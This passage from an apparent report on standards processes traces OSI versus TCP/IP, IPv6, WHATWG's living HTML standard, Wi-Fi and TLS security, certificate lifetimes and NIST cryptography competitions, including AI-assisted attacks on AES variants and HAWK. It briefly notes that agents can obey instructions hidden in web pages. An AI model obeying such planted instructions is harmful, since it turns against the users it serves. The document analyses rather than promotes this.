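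The federal government took about a year and a half to drop its requirement that agencies specify OSI. A panel of nine federal staff had a draft report out by January 1994, when Bradner discussed it in *Not Just GOSIP Anymore* (1994). In the final version, from May, the panel concluded that no single set of protocols could meet all the government's needs. NIST's *Availability of Report of the Federal Internetworking Requirements Panel* (1994) explained how to download the report by internet or OSI methods. The internet method needed a short address and a few typed commands, while the OSI method began with an address of more than 40 digits. In May 1995, NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) removed the OSI requirement, which had lasted less than five years, and allowed agencies to choose open standards from the IETF, ISO or the CCITT's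 successor.

### The revolt of July 1992

By 1992 the internet was using up its addresses, and its routers had to keep track of too many networks. *IP Version 7* (Chapin, 1 July 1992) set out the response of the Internet Architecture Board, which then oversaw the IETF. The board wanted to press ahead with CIDR, a less wasteful way of allocating addresses, and to start designing a new version of IP based on CLNP, OSI's datagram protocol. In a later exchange about *OSI*, Crocker said the board had cut off a consensus effort that was already making progress.

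The next day Craig Partridge sent *IPv7 (CLNP) a mistake* (1992) to five mailing lists. The IETF met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 13–17 July, and Russell described hundreds of engineers howling in protest and then sacking their leaders. The board did survive, but Crocker thought only personal respect for its members had saved it. Another participant in that exchange thought the board had made a misstep and the community had overreacted.

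The OSI protocol, CLNP, already existed, and NIST had written in 1991 that major vendors had GOSIP products on sale or soon would. Nobody had yet finished designing the alternative, so the protesters were not defending running code against a design that existed only on paper. CLNP also descended from the same datagram idea as IP. The protesters objected partly to how the board had decided and partly to OSI itself. Russell saw the episode as the classic example of a bias that led internet engineers to reject any technical insight from the OSI side.

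David Clark of MIT spoke on 16 July, at the end of the fourth day. In the slides for his talk, *A Cloudy Crystal Ball* (Clark, 1992), he rejected "kings, presidents and voting" and said he believed in "rough consensus and running code". The IETF took this as its creed, but the talk was mostly a warning. Clark called OSI yesterday's "standards elephant" and said today's was "right here". He set open processes that let everyone be heard against closed ones that make progress, and quick processes that keep up with reality against slow ones that leave time to think. He said the IETF was good at "responding to short term reality" and at building things that worked, but bad at setting long-term direction and at growing its processes to match its size.

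Clark's main example was security, which troubled him more than the strains of commercial growth, according to Russell (2014) in *The Internet and the Advantages of Autocratic Design, 1970s–1990s*. Clark called it "the problem we love to ignore" and summed up the plan at the time as leaving security to the computers at each end of a connection and praying. He observed that such failures get worse slowly and people adjust. A lost packet annoys someone the same day, but an insecure network can run for years before anyone suffers for it. The same may be true of an agent that connects to everything and misbehaves only occasionally.

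### Rival explanations for the result

The revisions of the 1970s are good evidence for the value of running code. ARPA's researchers found faults by using the protocols, while ISO's draft assumed connections at a time when local networks had already moved to datagrams. But OSI had running code too. By the mid-1980s, according to Pelkey's history, manufacturers were testing OSI products against each other on a network called OSINET, with the US government's help. The difference was that most of ARPA's testing came before its standards were fixed, while much of OSI's came after. ARPA's early testing produced a working protocol several years sooner, though not an obviously better one, if the National Research Council was right that TCP and TP-4 differed little.

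TCP/IP may also have benefited from what Russell calls "autocratic design". In the same exchange as Crocker's comparison, Andrew Sullivan summarised Russell's book as arguing that the internet's designers had to satisfy one customer, the Defense Department, while OSI's had to satisfy many. Russell's 2013 article adds that US government money shielded Cerf and Kahn from international politics. The 1983 deadline fits this account well, because only an organisation that controlled the whole network could have set it. Crocker replied that although the money and some important interventions came from above, daily progress depended on agreement among very independent people. The two accounts can both be true. ARPA's control explains how TCP/IP came to be finished and in use by 1983, but that control did not extend to the companies that adopted it later.

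Price may have mattered more to them. ARPA and another defence agency paid researchers to add TCP/IP to popular operating systems, including the version of Unix from the University of California, Berkeley, and anyone could implement the protocols for free. Makers of OSI equipment had to buy the standards from ISO on paper, one copy at a time. Marc Levilion, an engineer at IBM France, told Russell that OSI was more complete and more elaborate but expensive, while TCP/IP was free and only had to be loaded. IBM had invested heavily in OSI, so Levilion was hardly a partisan of the internet, but he was recalling events more than twenty years later. OSI software worked but was not free, a distinction that the slogan about running code obscures.

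*The Business of Internetworking* (Russell, Pelkey and Robbins, 2022) emphasises the role of private firms. Large organisations wanted to connect their computers, and start-ups such as 3Com and Cisco sold them the equipment to do so. Demand was strong, and US revenues from computer communications rose from $46 million in 1970 to $4.9 billion in 1988. At the Interop trade shows, manufacturers connected their products to a shared network where buyers could see which ones worked together. But OSI had its own trade show, Autofact, and its supporters included General Motors. Shows and start-ups helped whichever side had products ready to sell, so they probably did more to widen TCP/IP's lead than to create it.

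Each new network on TCP/IP also gave the next buyer another reason to choose it. By 1991 Pouzin himself was writing that governments and companies always recommended OSI, but that TCP-based products connected different systems more easily and quickly. The growing installed base explains why OSI could not catch up, but not how it fell behind.

The most serious alternative to the usual lesson may be that OSI's members had conflicting interests from the start. Charles Bachman, the first chairman, asked an audience in 1978 whether anyone could imagine ten competing computer companies and ten telephone companies agreeing in the foreseeable future. Day recalled that IBM's representatives played on the other delegates' quarrels "like a violin". Some of the concessions ended up in the standards, and Crocker said OSI "took the union of everyone's wish list". An address in X.400, the OSI-era email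 system, had to name the carrier that handled the mail, and he remembered business cards with several very long addresses that differed only in that field.

ARPA's group did not have to reach agreement with telephone monopolies, so nobody knows how well rough consensus would have worked with them. Simcoe's study of the IETF suggests that it would have been difficult to reach, since IETF standards took longer as companies joined. Bachman's committee might also have been quick if it had consisted of a few dozen researchers with one sponsor.

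Most of these causes can't be separated in this case because they occurred together. Berkeley Unix was running code, free and subsidized by the government, and it enlarged the installed base. OSI had both formal rules and quarrelling members. The government mandates are easier to compare, since each side had one at some point. ARPA's mandate for TCP/IP worked. It applied to a single network that ARPA could police, and several computers already ran the software when Postel published his plan. GOSIP, the mandate for OSI, applied to purchases across the whole federal government, but it allowed waivers, and buyers could keep using a cheaper alternative. Mandates seem to have worked for finishing a change that was already technically possible, but not for creating demand for a standard that users found harder to adopt.

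### What survived of OSI

Some OSI and related standards outlived the contest with TCP/IP. In 1988 the CCITT published X.509, a format for digital certificates, as part of X.500, its standards for a worldwide electronic directory. The directory was never adopted worldwide, but web browsers still use X.509 certificates to check which site they have reached. IS-IS, which ISO standardised for finding routes through OSI networks, now does the same job for IP inside many large internet providers. In 1990, two years before the revolt, the IETF published an extension that let IS-IS carry IP routes.

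Both came out of the slow process and have stayed in use for more than three decades. Engineers could adopt each without the rest of OSI, and both dealt with problems that changed slowly. The IETF had to adapt both for the internet, which also shows that people outside a formal committee can improve its text.

### IPv6, the IETF's own slow case

The IETF kept looking for a new version of IP after the revolt. It called for proposals and received many, including one that ran TCP over CLNP and reached the final three. The winner grew out of the Simple Internet Protocol, which already held version number 6 when the board wrote its draft. That is probably why the board called its own proposal version 7, according to an old message from Brian Carpenter that Hinden quoted in *IP version 7* (2020).

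Russell's timeline dates the definition of IPv6 to 1996, about four years after the board's draft. Choosing a text therefore took about as long as ISO now allows a committee that has an extension. Adoption took far longer. Russell put IPv6 at about 1% of global internet traffic in 2013. In 2025, a little under half of Google's users connected over IPv6, according to its public statistics. The first figure measures traffic and the second measures users, so they aren't directly comparable, but IPv4 was still very widely used almost thirty years after IPv6 was defined.

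Some participants blame the process for part of this. One, who signed himself randy on a network operators' mailing list, recalled that CIDR had already relieved the immediate shortage, but that fear of bad press pushed the IETF into "a seriously flawed technical compromise". A quarter of a century later, he wrote, operators were still cleaning up. That is one operator's opinion, and even a better design would have had to overcome the installed base of TCP/IP, which had earlier held back OSI. IPv6 computers cannot communicate directly with those that have only the old version, so a network that switched early still had to support both.

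In 1981 Postel could write to the managers of every computer on the ARPANET and give them a deadline for switching to TCP/IP. By 1996 thousands of companies, universities and governments owned parts of the internet, so no one could set a deadline for all of them.

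## HTML: from W3C versions to a continuously edited standard

Nobody can set a deadline for the whole web to update its pages. Millions of people write those pages in HTML, the language that tells a browser what is a heading, a link or a button, and old pages stay online for decades. A browser that stopped displaying them would lose users, so a new version of HTML has to work with existing pages. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) lost control of HTML after trying to replace it with a cleaner language.

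### The split

W3C published HTML in numbered versions and finished HTML 4.01 in December 1999. It then turned to XHTML, which gave the language the stricter syntax of XML, a general format for structured documents. Browsers work around errors in HTML pages, but XML requires them to stop at the first error. The next project, XHTML 2, also dropped compatibility with existing pages. Browser makers had little reason to implement a language that almost no pages used.

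In 2004, after a W3C workshop, people from Apple, the Mozilla Foundation and Opera Software set up the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG). WHATWG's *FAQ* gives their reasons as W3C's plans for XHTML, its lack of interest in HTML and its "apparent disregard for the needs of real-world web developers". This is the founders' account, but W3C's later decisions support it. According to Pulse 2.0's *W3C And WHATWG Agree To Collaborate On A Single Version Of HTML* (2019), W3C announced in October 2006 that it would work with WHATWG on HTML, and it closed its XHTML 2 group in 2009. It published HTML5 as a Recommendation, its name for a finished standard, in October 2014, eight years after it rejoined the work and almost 15 years after HTML 4.01.

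W3C and WHATWG split their editing again in 2012, leaving two HTML standards. WHATWG edited its text continuously, while W3C kept issuing numbered versions that drew on it. In a statement posted by van Kesteren (2016), WHATWG's HTML editors told other organisations that "deficient forks" (inferior copies that develop separately) were not the answer. In April 2018, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla opposed W3C's plan to approve version 4.1 of the DOM, the interface through which programs read and change a page. W3C had hundreds of other members, but the version did not advance, according to the ZDNet report *Browser vendors win war with W3C over HTML and DOM standards*.

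W3C and WHATWG signed an agreement on 28 May 2019 that settled the matter largely on WHATWG's terms (W3C, 2019). W3C dropped its plans for HTML 5.3 and DOM 4.1, and WHATWG's texts became the only ones under development. W3C kept the right to comment and to endorse dated snapshots. If the two bodies cannot settle a dispute, W3C may publish its own version, but WHATWG may then end the agreement. W3C now directs readers to WHATWG's text as the current HTML standard, which replaces all earlier versions.

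### How the text changes

WHATWG calls its documents "living standards". Its *Workstream Policy* allows only a standard's editor, or a deputy the editor appoints, to change the text. A Steering Group of Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla appoints the editors and can overrule or remove them. Anyone may propose a change without paying a fee. Editors look for rough consensus but decide for themselves when they have heard enough. Participants who disagree can appeal to the Steering Group.

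WHATWG's *Working Mode* sets the conditions for any change that affects browsers. Implementers, the organisations that make browser engines, must support the change. It should come with tests, and someone must file a bug report for every browser that fails them. An addition needs the support of at least two implementers, though this does not oblige them to build it. WHATWG's checklist for each HTML change is stricter and calls for two interested implementers "and none opposed".

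Denicola (2019), an HTML editor, explained that the rule requires two implementers to support adding a feature, but not to have finished implementing it. This is weaker than the IETF's test for an Internet Standard, but it applies before a feature enters the text, not only when a specification is considered for promotion. WHATWG also tries to avoid settling disagreements by making a feature optional, which is how OSI's committees handled datagrams and circuits. If browsers differ, the editor looks for a compromise, checks which behaviour suits existing pages, or sides with the majority.

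Tests became part of the process only after continuous editing had failed to keep browsers consistent. WHATWG's *Improving interoperability* (2017) gives the example of a 2007 change to the standard's rules for how browsers write out one kind of text block. Opera implemented the change in 2012. Firefox's developers did so in 2016, found that it broke existing pages and reversed it. The text had been wrong for nine years, even though editors were maintaining the standard. Van Kesteren recalled in *Testing standards* (2017) that people had assumed matching implementations would follow if a standard was detailed enough. In late 2016, the editors began asking for tests and bug reports with each HTML change. One contributor said that a browser maker could previously take years to adopt a change or object to it, even after a colleague had approved it.

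The tests go into web-platform-tests, a public suite that covers both WHATWG's and W3C's specifications. Anyone can run it on any browser and see what fails. W3C's 2017 presentation *Improving Web Standardization* counted about 1.3 million results each time a browser ran the suite. About 900,000 of these were for text encoding and only 89,000 for HTML, so the total is a poor measure of how thoroughly the suite covers any one standard.

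Browser makers also use the suite to decide what to fix. Each year, in a project called Interop, they and a few other companies choose a set of features and publish each browser's pass rate. WebKit's *Interop 2025* reported that the share of the selected tests that passed in every browser rose from 29% to 97% within the year. According to Mozilla's *Launching Interop 2026* (2026), the group picks features that already have stable specifications and good tests, and considers its members' resources. The figures therefore cover only work that the companies had agreed to do, but they suggest that public test results can shorten the time before a revision is in use.

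### One change, from proposal to browsers

On 23 August 2023, Keith Cirkel proposed in *Invoker Buttons* (keithamus, 2023) that a button should be able to open a dialog box without JavaScript, the web's programming language. Reviewers had found an earlier idea too hard to extend, so his version covered many kinds of action. Nine days later, an engineer offered to build a prototype for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. By early December, Mozilla supported the idea, and the proposal's backers had narrowed it to dialogs, pop-up panels and actions that page authors define.

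WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari, took longer. Cirkel asked its developers for their position on the feature in October 2023, in a request now titled *"command" and "commandfor" attributes*. In May 2024 a reviewer objected to the proposed names and warned that the feature could grow until it reinvented JavaScript. Contributors changed the names to "command" and "commandfor" that summer, and by 20 August WebKit's reviewers were ready to support the feature.

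Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2025) shows that shared tests were available by 17 February 2025 and that WHATWG had approved the text by 19 February. Chrome released invoker commands on 1 April and Firefox on 14 October, according to the Web platform features explorer's *Invoker commands*. Grzybek's *More invoker commands, and more reasons not to use JavaScript please* dates Safari's release to 12 December. Cirkel had worked on the WebKit implementation and also announced Firefox's release plan, so one determined contributor could get a change into several companies' browsers.

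Approval of the text took 18 months, and support in the last of the three browser engines took almost 28. The IETF standards Simcoe studied took about 25 months on average from first draft to last revision, so WHATWG was only somewhat faster, even though the feature was just two small additions to a button. The larger gain was that the feature did not have to wait for anything else. Under numbered versions, a feature that missed HTML5 by a month would have waited for the next edition. The contents were also fairly recent, since contributors were still changing the names seven months before the text was approved. Corrections of obvious mistakes go much faster, because an editor may make them without discussion.

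### Who can stop a change

The three main remaining browser engines are WebKit, Mozilla's Gecko and Google's Blink, which Microsoft now uses too. If an addition needs support from two of their makers and opposition from none, each maker can effectively veto it. Accessibility specialists, publishers and users can only use persuasion, which sometimes works. For example, a contributor offered corrections to the accessibility part of Cirkel's proposal the day after it appeared, and he welcomed them. But the checklist has no line for an accessibility objection, and WHATWG doesn't have to follow the advice of W3C's technical architecture group.

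The removal of XSLT shows how this works when many outsiders object. XSLT is a language from 1999 that can turn raw data, such as a news feed, into a readable page. On 1 August 2025, Mason Freed of Google asked WHATWG whether browsers should drop it. By October, when *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* (Freed, 2025) set out Chrome's plan, the developers of all three browser engines were in favour. Freed argued that XSLT relied on an ageing library that was behind recent security exploits and had gone unmaintained for about six months that year. He acknowledged that web developers' comments were negative overall. About 0.05% of page loads used XSLT's JavaScript interface, roughly fifty times the level at which Chrome usually considers a removal safe. Chrome went ahead in November 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *Your WordPress Sitemap Isn't Broken*), less than 16 months after Freed's question.

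In *Removing XSLT from the browser*, Tovey-Walsh (2025) expected the removal to break thousands of pages belonging to Saxonica, which makes XSLT software, and perhaps tens of thousands of others. He saw the removal as part of a drift towards a browser monoculture. It also affected projects that had no vote on it. A developer proposed that WordPress, whose software runs many of the world's websites, delete the XSLT file that made its site indexes readable to people, because browsers would no longer use it.

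Eric Meyer defended the process in *No, Google Did Not Unilaterally Decide to Kill XSLT* (2025). He wrote that someone at Mozilla had raised the idea of removing XSLT first, and that a browser maker can disable a feature for 1% of users, watch for bug reports and restore it if too much breaks. He conceded that outsiders could not easily see any of this. One of his readers replied that nobody is likely to file a bug report about a page made twenty years ago.

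Meyer answers the charge that Google acted alone, but not the complaint that a few companies could agree among themselves while most commenters disagreed. Still, the harm looks limited. By Freed's estimate, about 75% of the sites that used XSLT showed no visible damage without it, and a one-line fix repaired 82% of the rest, leaving between 4% and 5% broken. Every Chrome user got the security benefit, but hardly any would have known there was a discussion to join, so counting comments would have represented them poorly.

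Objections to WHATWG's editors date back to at least 2009. The blog post *WHATWG FAQ* (2009) accepted that a group could work without votes, but said that people who disagreed with an editor needed some recourse, such as forking. Anyone may still copy WHATWG's text and change it, but the failure of DOM 4.1 suggests that a fork has little effect if no browser implements it.

WHATWG replies that browser makers hold this power whatever the rules are, because an implementer can always ignore the text and build something else. Its editors call a standard that no browser follows "fiction". XHTML 2 is good evidence for this argument, since browsers did not change to match what W3C wrote. WHATWG's *Further working mode changes* adds that contributions are open to all, that the Steering Group exists mainly to settle disputes, and that the makers of other engines may be invited to join it if they win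 enough users.

The argument works best for standards meant to make products behave alike. A behavioural safety standard for AI agents may have to require something that developers would rather not do. If every clause needed their support, the standard would closely match what their agents already did and could add little.

### Citing a text that keeps changing

If a ministry's contract for a website requires conformance to the living HTML standard, the requirement can change between signature and delivery, and two laboratories that test the site a month apart may reach different results without either making a mistake. If a regulation refers to the living standard, an editor at a private organisation could change what the law requires, which some legal systems do not allow.

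A dated snapshot, like the dated releases of the agent protocol MCP, provides a fixed text while work on the next one continues. WHATWG permanently keeps a copy of each standard after every change. It discourages other standards bodies from citing these copies because they generally contain errors that editors have since corrected. About every six months, it also publishes a Review Draft, which leaves out any passage tagged "Objection Pending". These drafts exist mainly so that lawyers can check whether their company holds patents on anything in the text before the company commits to license those patents free of charge.

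A Review Draft that W3C has endorsed as a Recommendation is probably the most useful version for a buyer. Before endorsing a draft, W3C must show that it has had wide review. W3C also treats any feature without two implementations as informative rather than required, so the buyer is not asking for something that only one browser can do. W3C can also submit the text to ISO and IEC's joint committee for adoption as an international standard.

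Endorsement takes time, however. In its *Call for Review*, W3C put forward the DOM snapshot of 18 June 2019 and invited comments until 25 June 2020, when the snapshot was a year old. If W3C endorsed one snapshot a year with the same delay, L and R in the formula for content age would both be one year, and the latest endorsed snapshot would be 18 months old on average. The latest Review Draft would be three months old on average, but W3C would not yet have reviewed it.

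## Security standards: Wi-Fi, TLS, web certificates and NIST competitions

A fault in an encryption standard may go unnoticed, unlike one in an HTML standard, which usually shows up as a broken page. Messages can still arrive and products can still pass their interoperability tests while an eavesdropper reads the traffic. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about what may be a very large case of this. Researchers at each company, working independently with unreleased models, had discovered flaws in part of the internet's cryptography. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they were present the whole time people were using it without visible trouble.

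Security standards also have to withstand attackers, who read the standard, share tools and improve, so a standard can become unsafe without any change to its text. Networking faults such as cable noise don't adapt in this way, which makes security a closer precedent than networking for behavioural safety standards. An agent may do its ordinary work well and still obey instructions hidden in a web page, and the people who write such instructions keep trying new ones. The parallel is incomplete because some agent failures are accidents. Cryptographers can also usually agree on what counts as a break, and it is harder to agree on what counts as a failure in an agent's conduct.

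The delay that matters most in security runs from the discovery of a flaw to the day when most users have the fix.

### Wi-Fi: an interim fix for WEP

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) writes the 802.11 standards for wireless networks. Its first edition, in 1997, included an encryption method called Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP). For each packet, WEP combines the network's secret key with a 24-bit number and uses the result to generate a keystream, a run of bits that hides the message. Only about 16.8 million such numbers exist. If a device picks them at random, a repeat becomes more likely than not after about 4,800 packets, and two packets with the same number have the same keystream. An eavesdropper who combines the two encrypted packets cancels it out:

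C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (P₁ ⊕ K) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ K) = P₁ ⊕ P₂

Here P is a message, K the keystream and C the encrypted packet, and ⊕ gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. Anyone who can guess one message can then read the other. In August 2001 Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir published a more serious attack, which recovers the secret key itself by listening to enough traffic. Another team soon made it work with an ordinary wireless card.

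IEEE had a group working on a replacement, 802.11i, but its best encryption needed new chips. The Wi-Fi Alliance, the consortium that certifies wireless products, took the parts of the unfinished draft that would run on existing chips and announced them as Wi-Fi Protected Access (WPA) on 31 October 2002. The Alliance expected most vendors to offer WPA as a software update for certified products already in use. Its chairman, Dennis Eaton, said in InternetNews' *WPA* that IEEE's full standard was still about a year away, which was "a little too long". IEEE finished 802.11i in June 2004, about eight months later than he expected.

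WPA's designers knew it was a compromise. It changed the key for every packet and added a check against forged messages, but the check had to be simple enough to run on old chips. They aimed to stop all but about one forgery in a million, and made a network shut down for a minute if it detected two attempts close together. In 2008 researchers found a way to decrypt and forge short packets. By then 802.11i had given buyers a better option based on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which wireless networks still use.

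The slower standard also had a flaw, which had been there for 13 years when Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens described it in October 2017. They showed that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using, which made it repeat a keystream, much as WEP had done. Other researchers had proved the procedure secure in 2005, but their proof didn't cover when a device installs the key. Manufacturers could fix the flaw in software without waiting for a new standard, though many older phones never received the update.

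The Alliance could make manufacturers include WPA because, as The Register reported, from August 2003 it would certify only products that had it. But it had no power over equipment already in shops and homes. In 2005, intruders entered the network of the US retailer TJX through a store's WEP-protected Wi-Fi and stole the details of at least 45 million payment cards. The payment-card industry's security rules banned WEP from card systems only after June 2010. After the August 2001 attack, the interim fix took 14 months to announce, the full fix took 34 months to finish, and the ban on WEP in card systems took almost nine years.

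### TLS 1.3: attacking the draft first

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. The IETF published version 1.2 in 2008, and researchers then announced a series of attacks on it and its predecessors, including BEAST in 2011 and Lucky Thirteen in 2013. The cryptographers Kenneth Paterson and Thyla van der Merwe later described the process behind the older versions as "design-release-break-patch". For version 1.3, first drafted in April 2014, the IETF's working group tried to have researchers find flaws before the release.

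The working group designing TLS 1.3 invited researchers to analyse its drafts. Cas Cremers's team modelled the tenth draft in a program that searches for attacks. The team found that an attacker could impersonate a user under a proposed method for proving the user's identity after a connection had begun. The working group changed the design, and no finished products needed updating because none depended on it. In early 2016 researchers and engineers held a workshop on whether the protocol was ready.

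One objection was about network monitoring rather than a fault. In 2016 a representative of US banks asked the group to keep an older way of agreeing keys, which let a company that held a server's long-term key decrypt recorded traffic. Banks used this to monitor their own networks. The group refused because a thief who later obtained that key could do the same. In late 2018 ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, published a variant with the feature the banks wanted. This resembles the behaviour in Lerner and Tirole's model, where a sponsor who meets resistance in one body takes the technology to a friendlier one.

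By early 2017 TLS 1.3 was nearly finished, and browser makers began testing it on real connections. Some connections failed because some of the equipment that many companies and schools use to inspect network traffic cut off connections it did not recognise. Google enabled TLS 1.3 in Chrome, then disabled it after one manufacturer's equipment caused such failures. No proof of the protocol's security could have revealed this problem, because the fault was in other companies' products.

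The engineers eventually made TLS 1.3 look like TLS 1.2 to old equipment. A TLS 1.3 browser gives its version as 1.2 and puts the real version in a separate field that old equipment ignores. The opening exchange also imitates a TLS 1.2 connection resuming after a break, and includes dummy messages that have no other function. Working this out took much of 2017. The IETF published the standard in August 2018, 52 months after the first draft, which is about twice the average in Simcoe's data.

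Those months helped a good deal, but they did not make the design perfect. In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron found that when two computers share a secret key in advance, an attacker can trick one of them into a conversation with itself, a possibility earlier proofs had not considered. Still, the design has so far avoided anything like the run of attacks on its predecessors.

Adoption was quick where a few companies controlled the software and slow elsewhere. Chrome and Firefox released the final version of TLS 1.3 within about two months of its publication, and in 2020 the main browser makers disabled TLS 1.0 and 1.1. This cut off servers that supported nothing newer, but it set no deadline for servers on version 1.2 to upgrade. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that in December 2026, more than eight years after TLS 1.3 was published, the US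 National Security Agency (NSA) was still telling operators of national security systems to move to it. Servers that stay on version 1.2 will also lack algorithms that resist quantum computers, because the IETF is adding them only to version 1.3.

### Browser makers and certificate issuers

Encryption doesn't help a user who has connected to an impostor. A website therefore presents a certificate in which a company, the certificate issuer, vouches for the site's identity. These certificates use X.509, a format that survived OSI. Browsers come with a list of issuers they trust, and in general any issuer on it can vouch for any site, so one careless issuer can put users of any site at risk.

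In July 2011 an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, to create more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July but did not tell the public. At the end of August a user in Iran reported a warning from Chrome, which had a built-in list of the issuers Google used. Investigators later found that users at about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had encountered the false Google certificate. Within days of the user's report, browser makers released updates rejecting DigiNotar's certificates, and by 20 September the company was bankrupt.

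Rejecting a company's certificates ended DigiNotar within weeks, but this penalty was much harder to use against Symantec because so many sites relied on it. In March 2017 Google's engineers proposed to phase out trust in Symantec's certificates, saying that it had failed to supervise partners who issued them in its name. Google put the number of affected certificates at 30,000 or more, while Symantec put it at 127. Symantec was one of the largest issuers, and rejecting its certificates overnight would have cut users off from a sizeable part of the web. Chrome stopped accepting the last of them in October 2018, 19 months after the proposal, and Symantec had sold the business by then. Mozilla postponed its final removal of trust because more than 1% of the million most popular sites had not yet switched.

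The CA/Browser Forum sets the rules that issuers must follow. Issuers and browser makers vote separately, and a change needs two-thirds of the issuers' votes and a majority of the browser makers', which formally gives issuers a veto. In September 2019 every browser maker that voted backed a proposal to limit new certificates to 398 days, but the issuers defeated it. The following February, Apple announced that Safari would reject certificates valid for longer than that if they were issued from 1 September 2020. Google and Mozilla adopted the same limit, and the issuers complied because a certificate that Safari rejects is of little use to a public website.

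That history may help explain the next vote. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) cuts the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 47. Clint Wilson of Apple proposed it, and discussion opened on 28 January 2025. By 11 April, all four browser makers that voted and 25 certificate issuers had supported it, while five issuers had abstained and none had opposed it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Digital Certificate Lifespans to Fall to 47 Days by 2029* reports that the limit will fall to 200 days on 15 March 2026, 100 days a year later and 47 days on 15 March 2029. The forum agreed on the text in about ten weeks and gave websites almost four years to adapt fully.

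Wilson's main argument was that a certificate becomes less reliable with time, because it records what was true when the issuer checked it. Issuers could also reuse an old check of who controlled a domain for up to 398 days, so the evidence behind a valid certificate could be as much as 398 + 398 = 796 days old. By 2029, the reuse limit will fall to 10 days and the maximum age of the evidence to 47 + 10 = 57 days. The maximum age of a standard's content, L + R, is calculated the same way.

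The forum's rules had always required issuers to cancel some certificates within 24 hours, but many websites could never replace theirs that fast. Short lifetimes also make it easier to abandon a broken algorithm, because every certificate that uses it expires within weeks. Researchers published a serious attack on SHA-1, an algorithm used in signatures, in 2005, but the forum's rules for email certificates phased out its last uses only in 2026.

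Helme's *shorter certificates are coming* reproduces the reasons TWCA, a Taiwanese issuer, gave for abstaining. TWCA agreed that shorter lifetimes reduce risk but thought the step from 100 days to 47 was too drastic, because nobody could show users how dangerous 100 days would be. It also worried that sites unable to automate renewals might stop using encryption. Both points are reasonable. The forum set several dates partly so that it could change the plan if the early steps went badly, and the first limit of 200 days was a mild test of whether websites could cope.

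Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also run WHATWG, but there they write rules mostly for their own products, and each can refuse a feature it doesn't want to build. In the forum they write rules for another industry and control something that industry needs, which is probably why they can demand things that issuers would rather not do. A safety standard for agents might get similar force from a company that agents depend on, such as a payment network, as long as that company did not also sell agents.

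### Public attack as a method

In NIST's competitions for cryptographic algorithms, teams publish their designs, others try to break them, and NIST drops the ones that fail. The competitions deliberately allow time for these attacks, because surviving them is how an algorithm earns trust. NIST began its search for AES in 1997, accepted 15 candidates for the first round, and published the winner as a standard in 2001.

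AES has held up well. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model devised on a weakened version of AES, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one of its kind, but it doesn't apply to the full cipher. Nobody could carry it out even on the weakened version, because the attacker would need to have 2¹⁰⁵ messages of their choice encrypted.

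The most important competition since then addressed a weakness known since 1994, when the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break RSA, the most widely used public-key method. The same approach would also break RSA's successor, elliptic-curve cryptography. Nobody has built a large enough machine. NIST called for "post-quantum" replacements in December 2016, accepted 69 candidates and published its first three standards in August 2024. The two main ones are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures.

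The search lasted seven years and eight months, and some of the most useful attacks came late. In February 2022, five years in, a researcher broke the signature scheme Rainbow, which had reached the final round, in a weekend on a laptop. That July, weeks after NIST kept the scheme SIKE for further study, two researchers published an attack that broke it in about an hour. SIKE's basic design had been public since 2011. A process that stopped after three years might have standardised either scheme.

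NIST's early start on post-quantum standards also had an unplanned benefit. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the newly found weaknesses do not affect those standards, but they have not said which algorithms are affected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who infers that an attack needing no quantum computer has probably shown common 256-bit elliptic curves to be broken or much weaker than people thought. If he is right, more than twenty years of public scrutiny missed the weakness. But tested replacements had been available for over two years when the NSA issued its warning on 2 December 2026.

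### HAWK and the speed of review

Relying on one kind of mathematics is risky, so NIST called for further signature schemes in 2022. It mainly wanted schemes that did not use structured lattices, the regular high-dimensional grids behind ML-DSA. Any new lattice scheme would have to significantly outperform the ones already chosen or offer substantial extra security, according to the NIST slides *Update on the NIST standardization of additional signature schemes* (2025). NIST admitted 40 candidates in 2023 and kept 14 in October 2024, including HAWK, a lattice scheme with a new design. In December 2025, NIST used its public mailing list to encourage more attempts to break the candidates (Liu, 2025, *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*).

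NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) announced on 14 May that HAWK was among the nine candidates still in the competition. In June, Anthropic told HAWK's designers that it had found an attack on the scheme. A single researcher with a background in theoretical computer science, but no expertise in lattices, had worked with Claude Mythos Preview. The model's agents read the literature, ran experiments and wrote code to check the result, while the researcher mostly managed the project. The attack took about 60 hours to find, develop and verify, and cost about $100,000 in model usage.

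HAWK hides a highly structured lattice with a transformation, and its security depends on how hard that transformation is to undo. Earlier work had proved that finding a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would make an attack possible, and the model found one. In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Straznickas and Weis (2026) used it to turn the search for the key into a search for the shortest line between points in a lattice of about half the dimension. The work needed for such a search grows exponentially with the dimension, so this roughly halves the key's effective strength. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, Anthropic put the expected work at 2³⁸ steps instead of 2⁶⁴, about 67 million times fewer. Straznickas and Weis recovered a HAWK-256 key in a few hours on a single server, but larger keys remained impractical to attack.

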